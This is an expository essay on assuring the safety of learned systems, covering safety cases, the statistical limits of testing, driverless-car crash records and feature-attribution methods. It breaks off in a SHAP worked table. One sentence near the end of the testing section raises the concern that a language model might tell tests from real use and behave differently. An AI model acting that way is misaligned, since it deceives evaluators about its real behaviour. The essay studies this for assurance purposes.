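# Explainability, constrainability and the safety assurance of learned systems

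## What engineering confidence is and why learned systems put it in doubt

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Builders and shipwrights practised early forms of it. Today it is strictest for aircraft controls, nuclear shutdown systems and medical devices, nearly all of which depend on software. Engineers now also want to use learned systems in such applications. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Examples include the neural network that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car and the large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to produce text.

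Engineering confidence is justified belief, backed by reasons that others can check, that a system will meet its critical requirements in use. Learned systems often perform well but tend to lack a basis for such confidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at some stated, very low rate. It points out that, by this standard, much successful work on making AI more reliable does not amount to assurance, because it does not produce a justified bound on failures. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) contrasts traditional software engineering, where confidence comes from rigorous reasoning, domain knowledge and expert judgement, with generative AI, which produces sophisticated predictions about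 which one can make only probabilistic claims.

Much software has never needed engineering confidence. Shaw ranks applications by how bad a failure would be and by how likely a person is to notice trouble and step in, and over much of that range "good enough" software is acceptable. The argument about learned systems concerns applications where failures are grave and nobody is watching closely.

### How a conventional critical system earns confidence

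Engineers begin by identifying hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm. This takes method as well as experience. In HAZOP, one established technique, engineers consider what might happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or missing. The analysis applies only within an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to be used, since a braking routine that is safe on dry tarmac may be a hazard on ice.

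The engineers then change the design to address each hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example of fire, they can remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If that is not enough, they can add a suppression system, whose failure is then a new hazard to analyse. After some rounds of this, the engineers have requirements, which state what the system must bring about in the world, and they derive specifications from these requirements. A specification states precisely what a component must and must not do. Shaw considers the step from requirement to specification particularly hard, because it takes someone who understands both the world and the machine, and because people are notoriously bad at writing down everything they want.

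Engineers try to keep the critical parts of a system small and separate from the rest, a practice known as partitioning. Complexity makes faults more likely and harder to find, so the parts that need the closest scrutiny should be simple enough to examine thoroughly. If the separation works, a fault in an aircraft's entertainment system cannot affect the flight controls, and engineers don't have to examine the entertainment system to the same standard.

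Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking that follows into three verification tasks:

- Intent: engineers show that the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: they show that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specifications.
- Innocuity: they show that whatever the implementation contains beyond what the requirements asked for has no unacceptable effect. A programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole library, and the rest of the library then needs an argument of this kind.

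The scheme follows the Overarching Properties, a proposed basis for certifying civil aircraft in the United States. These properties are abstract, and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) notes that the lack of a clear checklist makes them harder to enforce. They still describe well what detailed standards are meant to achieve.

The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. (Many of the sources prefer the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.) The argument is structured as a tree. One claim about the whole system is at the top, supported by subclaims, which are supported by further subclaims or by evidence such as measurements, analyses and test results. The top claim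 has to be bounded, because otherwise an assessor cannot tell which evidence is relevant. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits it to operation within a defined scope, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says it should specify, among other things, the versions of the system and model, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk.

The safety claim for a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians is that, within its operating domain, it will stop before it hits one. The argument has two parts. The first is that once the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from collision, a recognition component will identify the object as a pedestrian if it is one. The second is that a car that starts braking at that point will stop in time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for the learned component of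 such a system, uses this four-second threshold and supports it by calculating stopping distances at different speeds. An assessor can check the second part by following the physics, asking about wet roads and redoing the calculation. The assessor can't check the first part this way, because a trained network does the recognition and there is no physics to follow.

### Where the steps fail for a trained network

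Programmers of conventional software write the rules that govern its behaviour. In machine learning, as Tambon and colleagues describe the shift, an algorithm infers the rules from examples. It adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the outputs match the training data well enough. Developers hope that a network that does well on the examples will do well on all similar inputs, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this.

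The first difficulty is specification. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, remark that data specify the behaviour of a learned component, with a set of sample inputs and desired outputs taking the place of a general statement. Such a statement is very hard to write. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a person can be and still have to be detected, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) adds posture, activity, clothing, lighting and the density of foot traffic.

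*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a logical definition of a pedestrian in terms of legs, torso, arms and head, but finds that this only moves the problem, since "leg" is as hard to specify over an array of pixels as "pedestrian". Published guidance on assurance has the same problem. A sample requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has the car identify, from 50 metres, pedestrians who are on or close to a crossing, which gives an exact distance but no exact definition of a pedestrian. Practitioners seem to accept this lack of precision. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer said that his field had high-level metrics for things like safety and traffic comfort, but that these were very different from a specification in the traditional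 sense.

Vague definitions can matter on the road. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's account of the investigation, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system then kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, other, bicycle and unknown. With each switch the car lost its basis for predicting her path, and it never established one. The crash shows how easily an ordinary person can fail to fit the categories that designers had in mind. It does not prove that a better definition would have saved her, because Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining sensor readings, which developers have since improved on.

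Some of this difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain if a person had written every line of the recognition software. Rueß and Burton distinguish problems caused by an open, unpredictable environment from problems caused by a particular learning technique. A missing specification is mostly a problem of the environment. But engineers turn to learning where they cannot write the specification, so the two kinds of problem tend to occur together.

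Training makes each of the three verification tasks harder. Intent is hard to verify because an engineer cannot compare a set of labelled images with a requirement and pronounce it complete. Correctness is reduced to agreement with the examples, which leaves the network's behaviour on all other inputs unverified, and Rueß and Burton note that a trained network may get even some of its training examples wrong. Innocuity may be the hardest to verify. Each line of a conventional program should trace back to a requirement, so an assessor can look for lines that don't, but no weight in a network traces back to anything in particular, so the assessor cannot tell which parts are unneeded.

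The weights also contain no readable reason for any single output. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but judge it still some way from the understanding that assurance needs. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes that understanding as knowing how a system works, how it fails, and why it has the critical properties that its use requires.

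Conventional practice was already weak at assuring behaviour that depends on data. Shaw recalls the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a flawed configuration file for a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. The company had validated its code months before, and the faulty release contained only data. In a learned system, nearly all of the behaviour comes from data.

### Explaining, constraining and verifying

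Three kinds of thing could make up for what training leaves out, but people discussing "trustworthy AI" often conflate them.

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system behaves as it does. There are two main ways to provide it. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The model itself remains opaque, and the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple enough that people can read its reasoning directly, so the model is its own explanation. A system can still be faulty when people can read all its rules. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which ran on readable rules written by people, gave faulty output because rules that were reasonable individually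 could be inconsistent or incomplete together.

Constraining a system means keeping its behaviour within stated bounds, either through its own structure or through something outside it. For example, a controller is constrained if its output stage cannot command more than a certain force, whatever the network behind that stage computes.

"Verify", in the sense that matters most below, means to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Engineers also use the word for checking one document or product against another, as in the three tasks above, so "formal verification" is a less ambiguous name for proof. A structural guarantee is a property that holds for every input in a stated set, whether by construction or by proof.

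People who work on certification treat specifiability, explainability and verifiability as separate problems. Pagetti (2022), presenting for a French and Canadian working group on the certification of machine learning, listed them as three of seven main challenges. Success with one is no evidence of success with the others, because engineers can prove properties of a network that nobody understands, and a clear explanation of a model can show that it is unsafe.

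### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place the case against trusting an opaque learned system in a critical role can be short:

1. Critical claims either cover all conditions in the operating domain or demand a very low rate of failure.
2. Observation of a system's behaviour cannot, by itself, support claims of either sort.
3. Confidence in such claims must therefore rest on understanding why the system behaves as it does, on constraints that hold its behaviour within bounds, or on proof.
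4. A learned system comes out of training with none of these, unless someone supplies them.

A learned system therefore does not warrant engineering confidence in a critical role if nobody has supplied any of them, however good its record so far.

Burton gives both sorts of critical claim a precise form. Let *I* be the set of possible inputs, *M* the learned system, *A(i)* the statement that input *i* satisfies the assumptions about the operating domain, and *G(i, M(i))* the statement that the system's output for *i* satisfies the safety guarantees. The strict claim is then

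for all *i* in *I*: *A(i)* ⇒ *G(i, M(i))*.

The weaker claim allows some failures. It weights each input by how often it occurs in the operating domain and requires that, among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the guarantee holds with at least some minimum probability:

P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the acceptance criterion. How high *AC* must be depends on the application. For a catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate at about one in a billion hours of flight.

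Observation cannot establish the strict claim, because tests only sample the inputs and the claim covers all of them. Supporting the weaker claim would take a great deal of testing, since the system would have to run without failure for about as long as the interval between failures that one hopes to demonstrate. Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise how often each situation occurs in something as varied as road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The argument is much weaker for a failure rate of one in a thousand, where direct testing is demanding but may be feasible.

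The step to understanding, constraint or proof is the one most open to challenge. Human drivers are an apparent counterexample, because they hold licences even though nobody can read their brains or prove them correct. But confidence in human driving rests on an enormous record, with a fatal accident rate in the United States of a little over ten per billion miles. No aviation authority would accept that rate from an autopilot. The example shows that observation can support a modest claim after the fact, but not that it can support the strong claim the maker of a new system has to offer in advance.

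This step does not require certainty, which conventional assurance does not provide either. Burton regards most safety assurance as inference from evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby express the outcome as a degree of belief, such as 95% confidence that a system contains no faults. Conventional assurance differs in that its evidence includes reasons, drawn from the design, to expect faults to be absent. Those reasons make a feasible amount of testing far stronger evidence than it would be alone.

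The premise about what training leaves out describes a default, and the exceptions matter most in practice. Designers can choose a readable model, prove some properties of some networks, or build limits around a network they cannot read. Whether any of this is strong enough to support critical claims is an empirical question, and the answer differs from case to case.

The three sources of confidence can partly substitute for one another, so the argument does not require every system to be explainable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that flies under the control of a learned system and counts as safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect a breach, and a conventional guidance system can take over and steer the aircraft back, so nobody needs to know why the learned system made a particular turn. The *Guidance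 on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* says more generally that where components that were not learned provide redundancy, less of the burden of assurance may fall on the learned one.

Substitution works only where there is a specification, because a proof needs a formal statement and a constraint needs a boundary to enforce. The requirement "stay inside this airspace" provides both, whereas "recognise every pedestrian" provides neither. People can ask why a network classified something as a shadow without first defining "pedestrian", but they still need a standard for judging whether the reason was a good one.

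### Two responses

Engineers have answered the argument in two broad ways, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. Those who take the dependability perspective trust the learned part as little as possible. They assume it will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems, some conventionally engineered, that check its actions and override unsafe ones. Engineers already handle off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical products this way. Those who take the trustworthiness perspective gather assurance about the learned part itself, through careful training, analysis, testing and restrictions built into the model.

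Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of designs, based on how much "credit" the safety case takes for the good behaviour of the learned component. Most real designs fall somewhere in the middle. In their position paper, they call the alignment of opaque models an intractable problem and urge engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and instead pursue the safe use of AI.

Rueß and Burton accept that a conventional safe channel can take the AI out of the critical path, but they think this works only for a rather small class of systems, those that add a limited amount of learning to otherwise familiar automation. For more autonomous systems, they propose measuring uncertainty throughout the design, reducing it to tolerable levels, and presenting the overall argument in a safety case. They describe this approach as early-stage and partly speculative.

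The disagreement is largely about perception. A guard that checks whether a car's next manoeuvre is safe needs the positions of pedestrians, and usually only another learned system can provide them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this and conclude that such systems need both perspectives. Designers can sometimes remove the need for learned perception by changing the task, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track instead of a street shared with pedestrians.

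## How much confidence testing alone can give

No feasible amount of testing can show by itself that a system meets the strictest safety targets, though Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the press and public tend to blame serious system failures on too little testing. A short calculation shows why testing has this limit and which weaker claims it can support.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

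Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then exp(−λ*n*). After *n* failure-free hours, engineers can rule out any rate that would have made such a run 5% likely or less. The boundary is where exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After a thousand failure-free hours, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three failures per thousand hours.

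Showing that a system meets a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real use, that testers notice every failure, and that nobody changes the system during testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked a slightly different question: how likely is a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure to run for another *t*? For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derived a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so *n* hours without failure give an even chance of *n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this result to aircraft and find that even odds of getting through the next billion hours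 require a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. This is a third of the figure above because it supports a weaker conclusion. After a test of more realistic length, such as a thousand hours without failure, the formula gives a chance of about one in a million of a further billion.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers should expect to wait to see one failure. They assumed a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

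Fixing faults as testing finds them brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to under 0.1% after six. They estimated that it would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

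Testing alone can be enough for some systems. If a system has to respond only rarely and each trial is quick, testers can cover decades of use in a short time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers could show in 1.3 years that it meets the aircraft target. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, since a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where the target is one failure in a thousand hours, three thousand hours of testing without a failure are enough.

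### What prior understanding adds

These calculations treat the system as a black box, ignoring what the engineers know about how they built it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that includes this knowledge.

Let *p* be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system contains no fault that could make it fail dangerously. If it does contain such faults, it fails at some constant rate *r*. A fault-free system is certain to survive any test, and a faulty one survives *n* hours with probability exp(−*rn*). The overall chance of surviving *n* hours is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)exp(−*rn*). Dividing the chance of surviving *n* + *m* hours by this gives the chance that a system which has already survived *n* hours will survive *m* more:

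[*p* + (1 − *p*)exp(−*r*(*n* + *m*))] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)exp(−*rn*)].

Nobody knows *r*, so the conservative choice is the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. Very high and very low rates reduce that chance only slightly, because the test would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a very high rate, and one with a very low rate would probably not cause a failure in the next *m* hours. With *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 10*n*, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once every 4*n* hours, because the test could easily have missed it and it will probably cause a failure in the period ahead. Even then, the system has about a 96% chance of surviving a further period ten times as long as the test. For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of 1 in 11.

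Nearly all of that difference comes from *p*. Without any testing, engineers who are 95% sure that there are no faults can expect at least a 95% chance of survival over any period. The test only cuts the worst-case chance of failure from 5% to a little under 4%. If they start out 50% sure, the worst-case chance of survival after the same test is about 60%, and if they start out 10% sure, it is about 16%.

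A remaining 4% chance of failure may be closer than it seems to the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target rate implies roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Engineers can also build confidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in its first year of service, so engineers may need confidence in just the first 100,000 flight hours. With the tenfold multiplier, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible. The first year's flying then serves as the test for the second year, when the fleet is larger.

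All of this depends on having good grounds for *p*. Littlewood and Strigini required a scientific foundation for any strong prior belief, and in 1993 they doubted that anyone could provide one for complex software. One possible foundation is the track record of the development method. If a method has succeeded on all *k* earlier projects, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed on the next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which looks close to what the calculation needs. But a success here means a product that truly met the ultra-high target, which is very hard to know, and the new product has to resemble the old ones closely. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts apply to conventional software as well as to machine learning. Conventional aviation does have a long safety record, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as vindicating its methods of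 assurance.

Engineers have much less evidence for *p* in a learned system. In conventional work, *p* rests on reasons in the design for expecting no faults, and training supplies no such reasons by default. Often the network also makes visible mistakes on its test data, so the chance that it makes no mistakes is zero. Engineers can fairly reply that only some mistakes are dangerous. A car that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame may detect her in the next, well before it needs to brake. But they then need evidence about how mistakes combine. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude only that learned systems "may" be ineligible for the method. If engineers could prove the relevant property of a network, or keep the network from controlling anything dangerous, they would again have grounds for *p*, but it would apply to the proof or the surrounding system, and the grounds would not come from the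 training.

### Relying on what nobody can explain

Doctors prescribe some medicines whose mechanism is unknown, because trials have shown that patients do better with them. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London drew on this practice to argue that evidence of reliability can be enough to justify using a system even if nobody can explain how it works. This is a serious challenge to the argument that engineering confidence needs understanding, constraint or proof, since medicine has lives at stake and high standards of evidence.

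The comparison with drugs is a strong argument against accepting an explanation in place of a trial. A plausible explanation of why a drug or a neural network should work doesn't guarantee that it does. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than a readable one on patients like a hospital's own, the readable model is the better choice for that hospital only if it has some further advantage.

By the same rule, however, a drug trial in which none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm shows only, with 95% confidence, that the harm affects no more than about one patient in a thousand. Regulators and doctors can accept this bound because they weigh it against the harm of leaving the disease untreated. An aircraft's controls have to meet a far stricter bound, and there is no untreated disease to weigh against the risk of their failure. The medicines argument therefore supports relying on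 tested but unexplained systems where a moderate failure rate is tolerable, but it gives little support for relying on them where the limit is one failure in a billion hours.

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but developers retrain models, and the patients and equipment around a model change too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of American researchers, notes that clinical trials are the traditional way to show safety in healthcare but that existing methods often fit poorly with AI systems whose data keep changing. It reports a lack of statistical tools for retraining models on new patients while keeping evaluation rigorous, and it warns that any new patient may differ from the training data.

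### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of how much confidence a safety record can give without an explanation of how the system makes decisions. They depend on learned perception, they drive very long distances, and their record can be compared with that of human drivers.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same three-over-*n* rule, with miles in place of hours, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

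Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes longer. If they were 20% safer, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions use a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from an exact formula. It matters little for the 11 billion figure, because that many miles would produce about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonably accurate. Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are much more common than deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers.

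When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death. Its cars were in about three, regardless of who was at fault. Their rate of crashes that caused any injury was 82% lower than the human benchmark.

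These are Waymo's own calculations, but they start from crash reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. The count of serious crashes depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. An outside count supports the same conclusion. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted only crashes serious enough that police would probably have heard about them had a person been driving, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

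Chance does not plausibly explain three serious crashes where one would expect 58. For injuries, on these streets and over this period, the record alone is good evidence that the cars have been safer than average human drivers. Nobody had to explain the networks to obtain this evidence, so it counts against the view that confidence in an opaque system is never justified.

For fatal crashes, however, Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach statistical significance, and it does not report them as a separate category. Its mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record free of deaths and uses a national benchmark that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. A small record can be weak evidence even when it is clean. In a 2026 update, Waymo reported that its cars had been in no serious crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver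 would have been in roughly 1.2 over the same miles. A driver no better than average would have matched that record by luck about 30% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby report a widely held view that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating the lower figure would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or around 130 years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace of about four million miles a week.

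#### Updates, new conditions and rare events

Waymo's 271 million miles combine the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them up would leave too few for each. The total is reasonable for estimating the effect of the whole programme so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest release. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse a bad fix can make a system. The only way to be sure from testing alone is to run the changed software for a long time. At four million miles a week, a single release would have to stay in service for almost 16 months without a death to reach the 275 million miles on its own.

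Engineers of conventional products get around this by changing one part at a time, so they can test the new part separately and argue that the rest is as good as before. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so it may be hard to identify any part that stayed the same. Developers can still argue that their process reliably produces good releases, but then the confidence comes from the process and how well it screens each candidate. Waymo seems to agree. It says that it decides whether each release is safe enough through a separate safety framework and safety case, and that the crash statistics are not meant to settle that question.

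Changes in the environment raise a similar problem, because a reliability figure describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test software in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The cities in Waymo's figures have no appreciable snowfall, so the figures contain almost no evidence about snow. Even within those cities, an overall average can hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

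Some events are too rare to have appeared in the record. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo's. The Cruise car then dragged the victim for several yards. Few test programmes would have included that sequence. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though its poor initial response probably contributed. A fleet also concentrates the risk from rare events, because every car runs the same software. *Science of Safe AI* notes that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet that makes the same unsafe choice. An event that affects every car at once, such as a faulty update, could do more damage in a day than anyone would expect from years of ordinary crash statistics.

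### Average performance and the worst case

Worden (2026) takes a much harder line on testing in *AI and World Models*, claiming that a neural network which passes a test case "has only passed that test case, and nothing more." He argues that engineers test a device mainly to gain confidence in a theory of how it works, and they use that theory to predict its behaviour in other cases. The only complete theory of a large network is the list of its billions of weights, which nobody can use to predict anything except by running the network. Passing tests therefore gives no grounds for confidence in how the network will behave in untested cases.

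Worden's main illustration is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table. Nobody knows where the table came from. The program gets 120 test cases right. Worden says the tests show only that those 120 entries are correct, because any other entry might be wrong.

That claim is too strong, as the three-over-*n* rule shows. Suppose the testers drew the 120 cases at random from the same mix of sums that users will ask for. If the table had wrong answers for more than about 2.5% of those sums, the chance of passing all 120 tests would have been less than 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident, without any theory of the table, that the program will get at least 97.5% of its users' sums right. Random sampling justifies generalizing from the tested sums to the untested ones, for which Worden relies on a theory, and it would do the same for a neural network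 of any size.

Worden considers a statistical reply in a footnote. He grants that each success should raise the probability that the multiplier is correct, but says the starting probability may be so small that no finite number of tests would bring it near certainty. This is right about correctness on every input, and learned systems have the same difficulty with *p*. But estimating the average error rate doesn't require a starting probability that the table is perfect. Worden also accepts, as a safe application, a self-driving taxi with better expected safety than human drivers, as long as nobody can sabotage it. It is hard to see how anyone could know a taxi's expected safety if a passed test were evidence only about the case tested. He would answer that the safety argument has to cover the whole system, including an outer control that can veto the network. That may well be good engineering,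 but the crash statistics are still evidence from a sample.

His claim is much closer to the truth about individual cases. The 120 successes give no assurance about any particular sum the testers did not try, and a wrong entry could be right next to one they did try. With a network, a small change to an input might likewise produce a very different output. Random testing can support Burton's weaker claim, which allows some failures, when the required probability is modest. Only a complete check of the inputs, or an argument about how the system works, can support his strict claim, which covers every input.

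The gap becomes important when somebody is looking for the bad entries. A random sample represents ordinary users, who ask for whatever sums they need. An attacker who finds one wrong entry can ask for it a thousand times, and the measured error rate then no longer describes the system in use. The sample also loses its value if the system can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, which is a concern with large language models. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would not help, because the test conditions no longer match the conditions of use.

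## What post-hoc explanation methods compute and what they leave undetermined

Post-hoc explanation methods appeal to engineers because an account of how a model works could help them predict its behavior on untested inputs. Most popular methods give local explanations, which explain the model's output for a single input. Many of these are feature attributions, which score each input feature, such as a sensor reading or a pixel, by its contribution to the output.

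All of these methods compress a model's behaviour into a few numbers or a short rule, and two quite different models can have the same summary. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on which other models would have the same explanation.

Suppose a car detects obstacles with a camera, which gives a score *a*, and a radar, which gives a score *b*. Each score runs from 0 (nothing ahead) to 1 (certainly an obstacle), and the car brakes if the combined score is above 0.4. One possible model multiplies the two scores, *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*. Another averages them, *g*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2. For the input (1, 1), both models output 1 and the car brakes.

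### What each method computes

The gradient is the simplest explanation. It lists the partial derivatives of the model *M* at the input *x*₀, the rates at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of *f* is (*b*, *a*), so at (1, 1) it is (1, 1). The gradient of *g* is (½, ½) everywhere. A gradient describes the model at a single point and does not show how far one can move from that point before the rates change.

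Two common variants average gradients over more of the input space. SmoothGrad takes the average over random points near *x*₀, so it concerns a neighbourhood. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, which is a reference input *z* such as an all-black image. It averages each partial derivative along the straight line from *z* to *x*₀ and multiplies the result by the distance that the feature has moved:

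IG*ⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *zⱼ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*M*/∂*xⱼ* (*z* + *t*(*x*₀ − *z*)) d*t*.

The result is an average over a line, and most of that line may be far from the input.

LIME fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near *x*₀. It draws random inputs *x*′ around *x*₀, runs the network on each, and looks for a weight for each feature such that the weighted sum of the features comes close to the network's outputs. As Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) define it in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, LIME chooses the weights β that minimise

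average of (β·*x*′ − *M*(*x*′))² + λ‖β‖²,

where the second term penalises large weights. The weights are the explanation. LIME concerns a neighbourhood whose size the user chooses, and since it minimises an average error, the fit can be poor at any particular point.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the output is the payoff. SHAP starts from a baseline input and switches its features, one after another, to the values they have in *x*₀. It records how much the output changes when feature *j* is switched, and averages this change over every order in which the switching could happen. To write this as a formula, let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in the set *S* have their values from *x*₀ and the rest come from the baseline. With *d* features, the score is

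φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *j*. The baseline can be a single input, but users more often take the whole training set and average over it. A SHAP score is therefore an average over inputs that may lie anywhere. Some of them may never occur in practice, because the usual implementation mixes feature values without checking that the combination is realistic. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at *x*₀ and the average output over the baseline, a property called completeness.

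An anchor is a rule that defines a box around the input *x*₀, such as "camera at least 0.65 and radar at least 0.65". Its precision is the share of inputs in the box that get the same decision as *x*₀, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that fall in the box. At 95% precision, 5% of the inputs in the box get a different decision, so only a perfect anchor, with 100% precision, holds for the whole box. The example rule is a perfect anchor for both brakes, because inside the box *f* never falls below 0.4225 and *g* never falls below 0.65.

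A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different decision from the original input *x*₀. With the multiplying model, for example, the car would not have braked if both scores had been 0.6. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input to *x*₀ with a different decision, so every closer input gets the same decision as *x*₀. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different decision that a search finds, and it shows the decision only for that input and *x*₀. Practical algorithms produce the weak kind because they search locally, for instance by following the gradient.

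### Two brakes with the same explanation

With two features, SHAP uses only two orders, so calculating the camera's score at (1, 1) against the baseline (0, 0) takes a few lines.

| Step | Change in *f* = *ab* | Change in *g* = (*a* + *b*)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera first: (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 0 to 0, a rise of 0 | 0 to 0.5, a rise of 0.5 |
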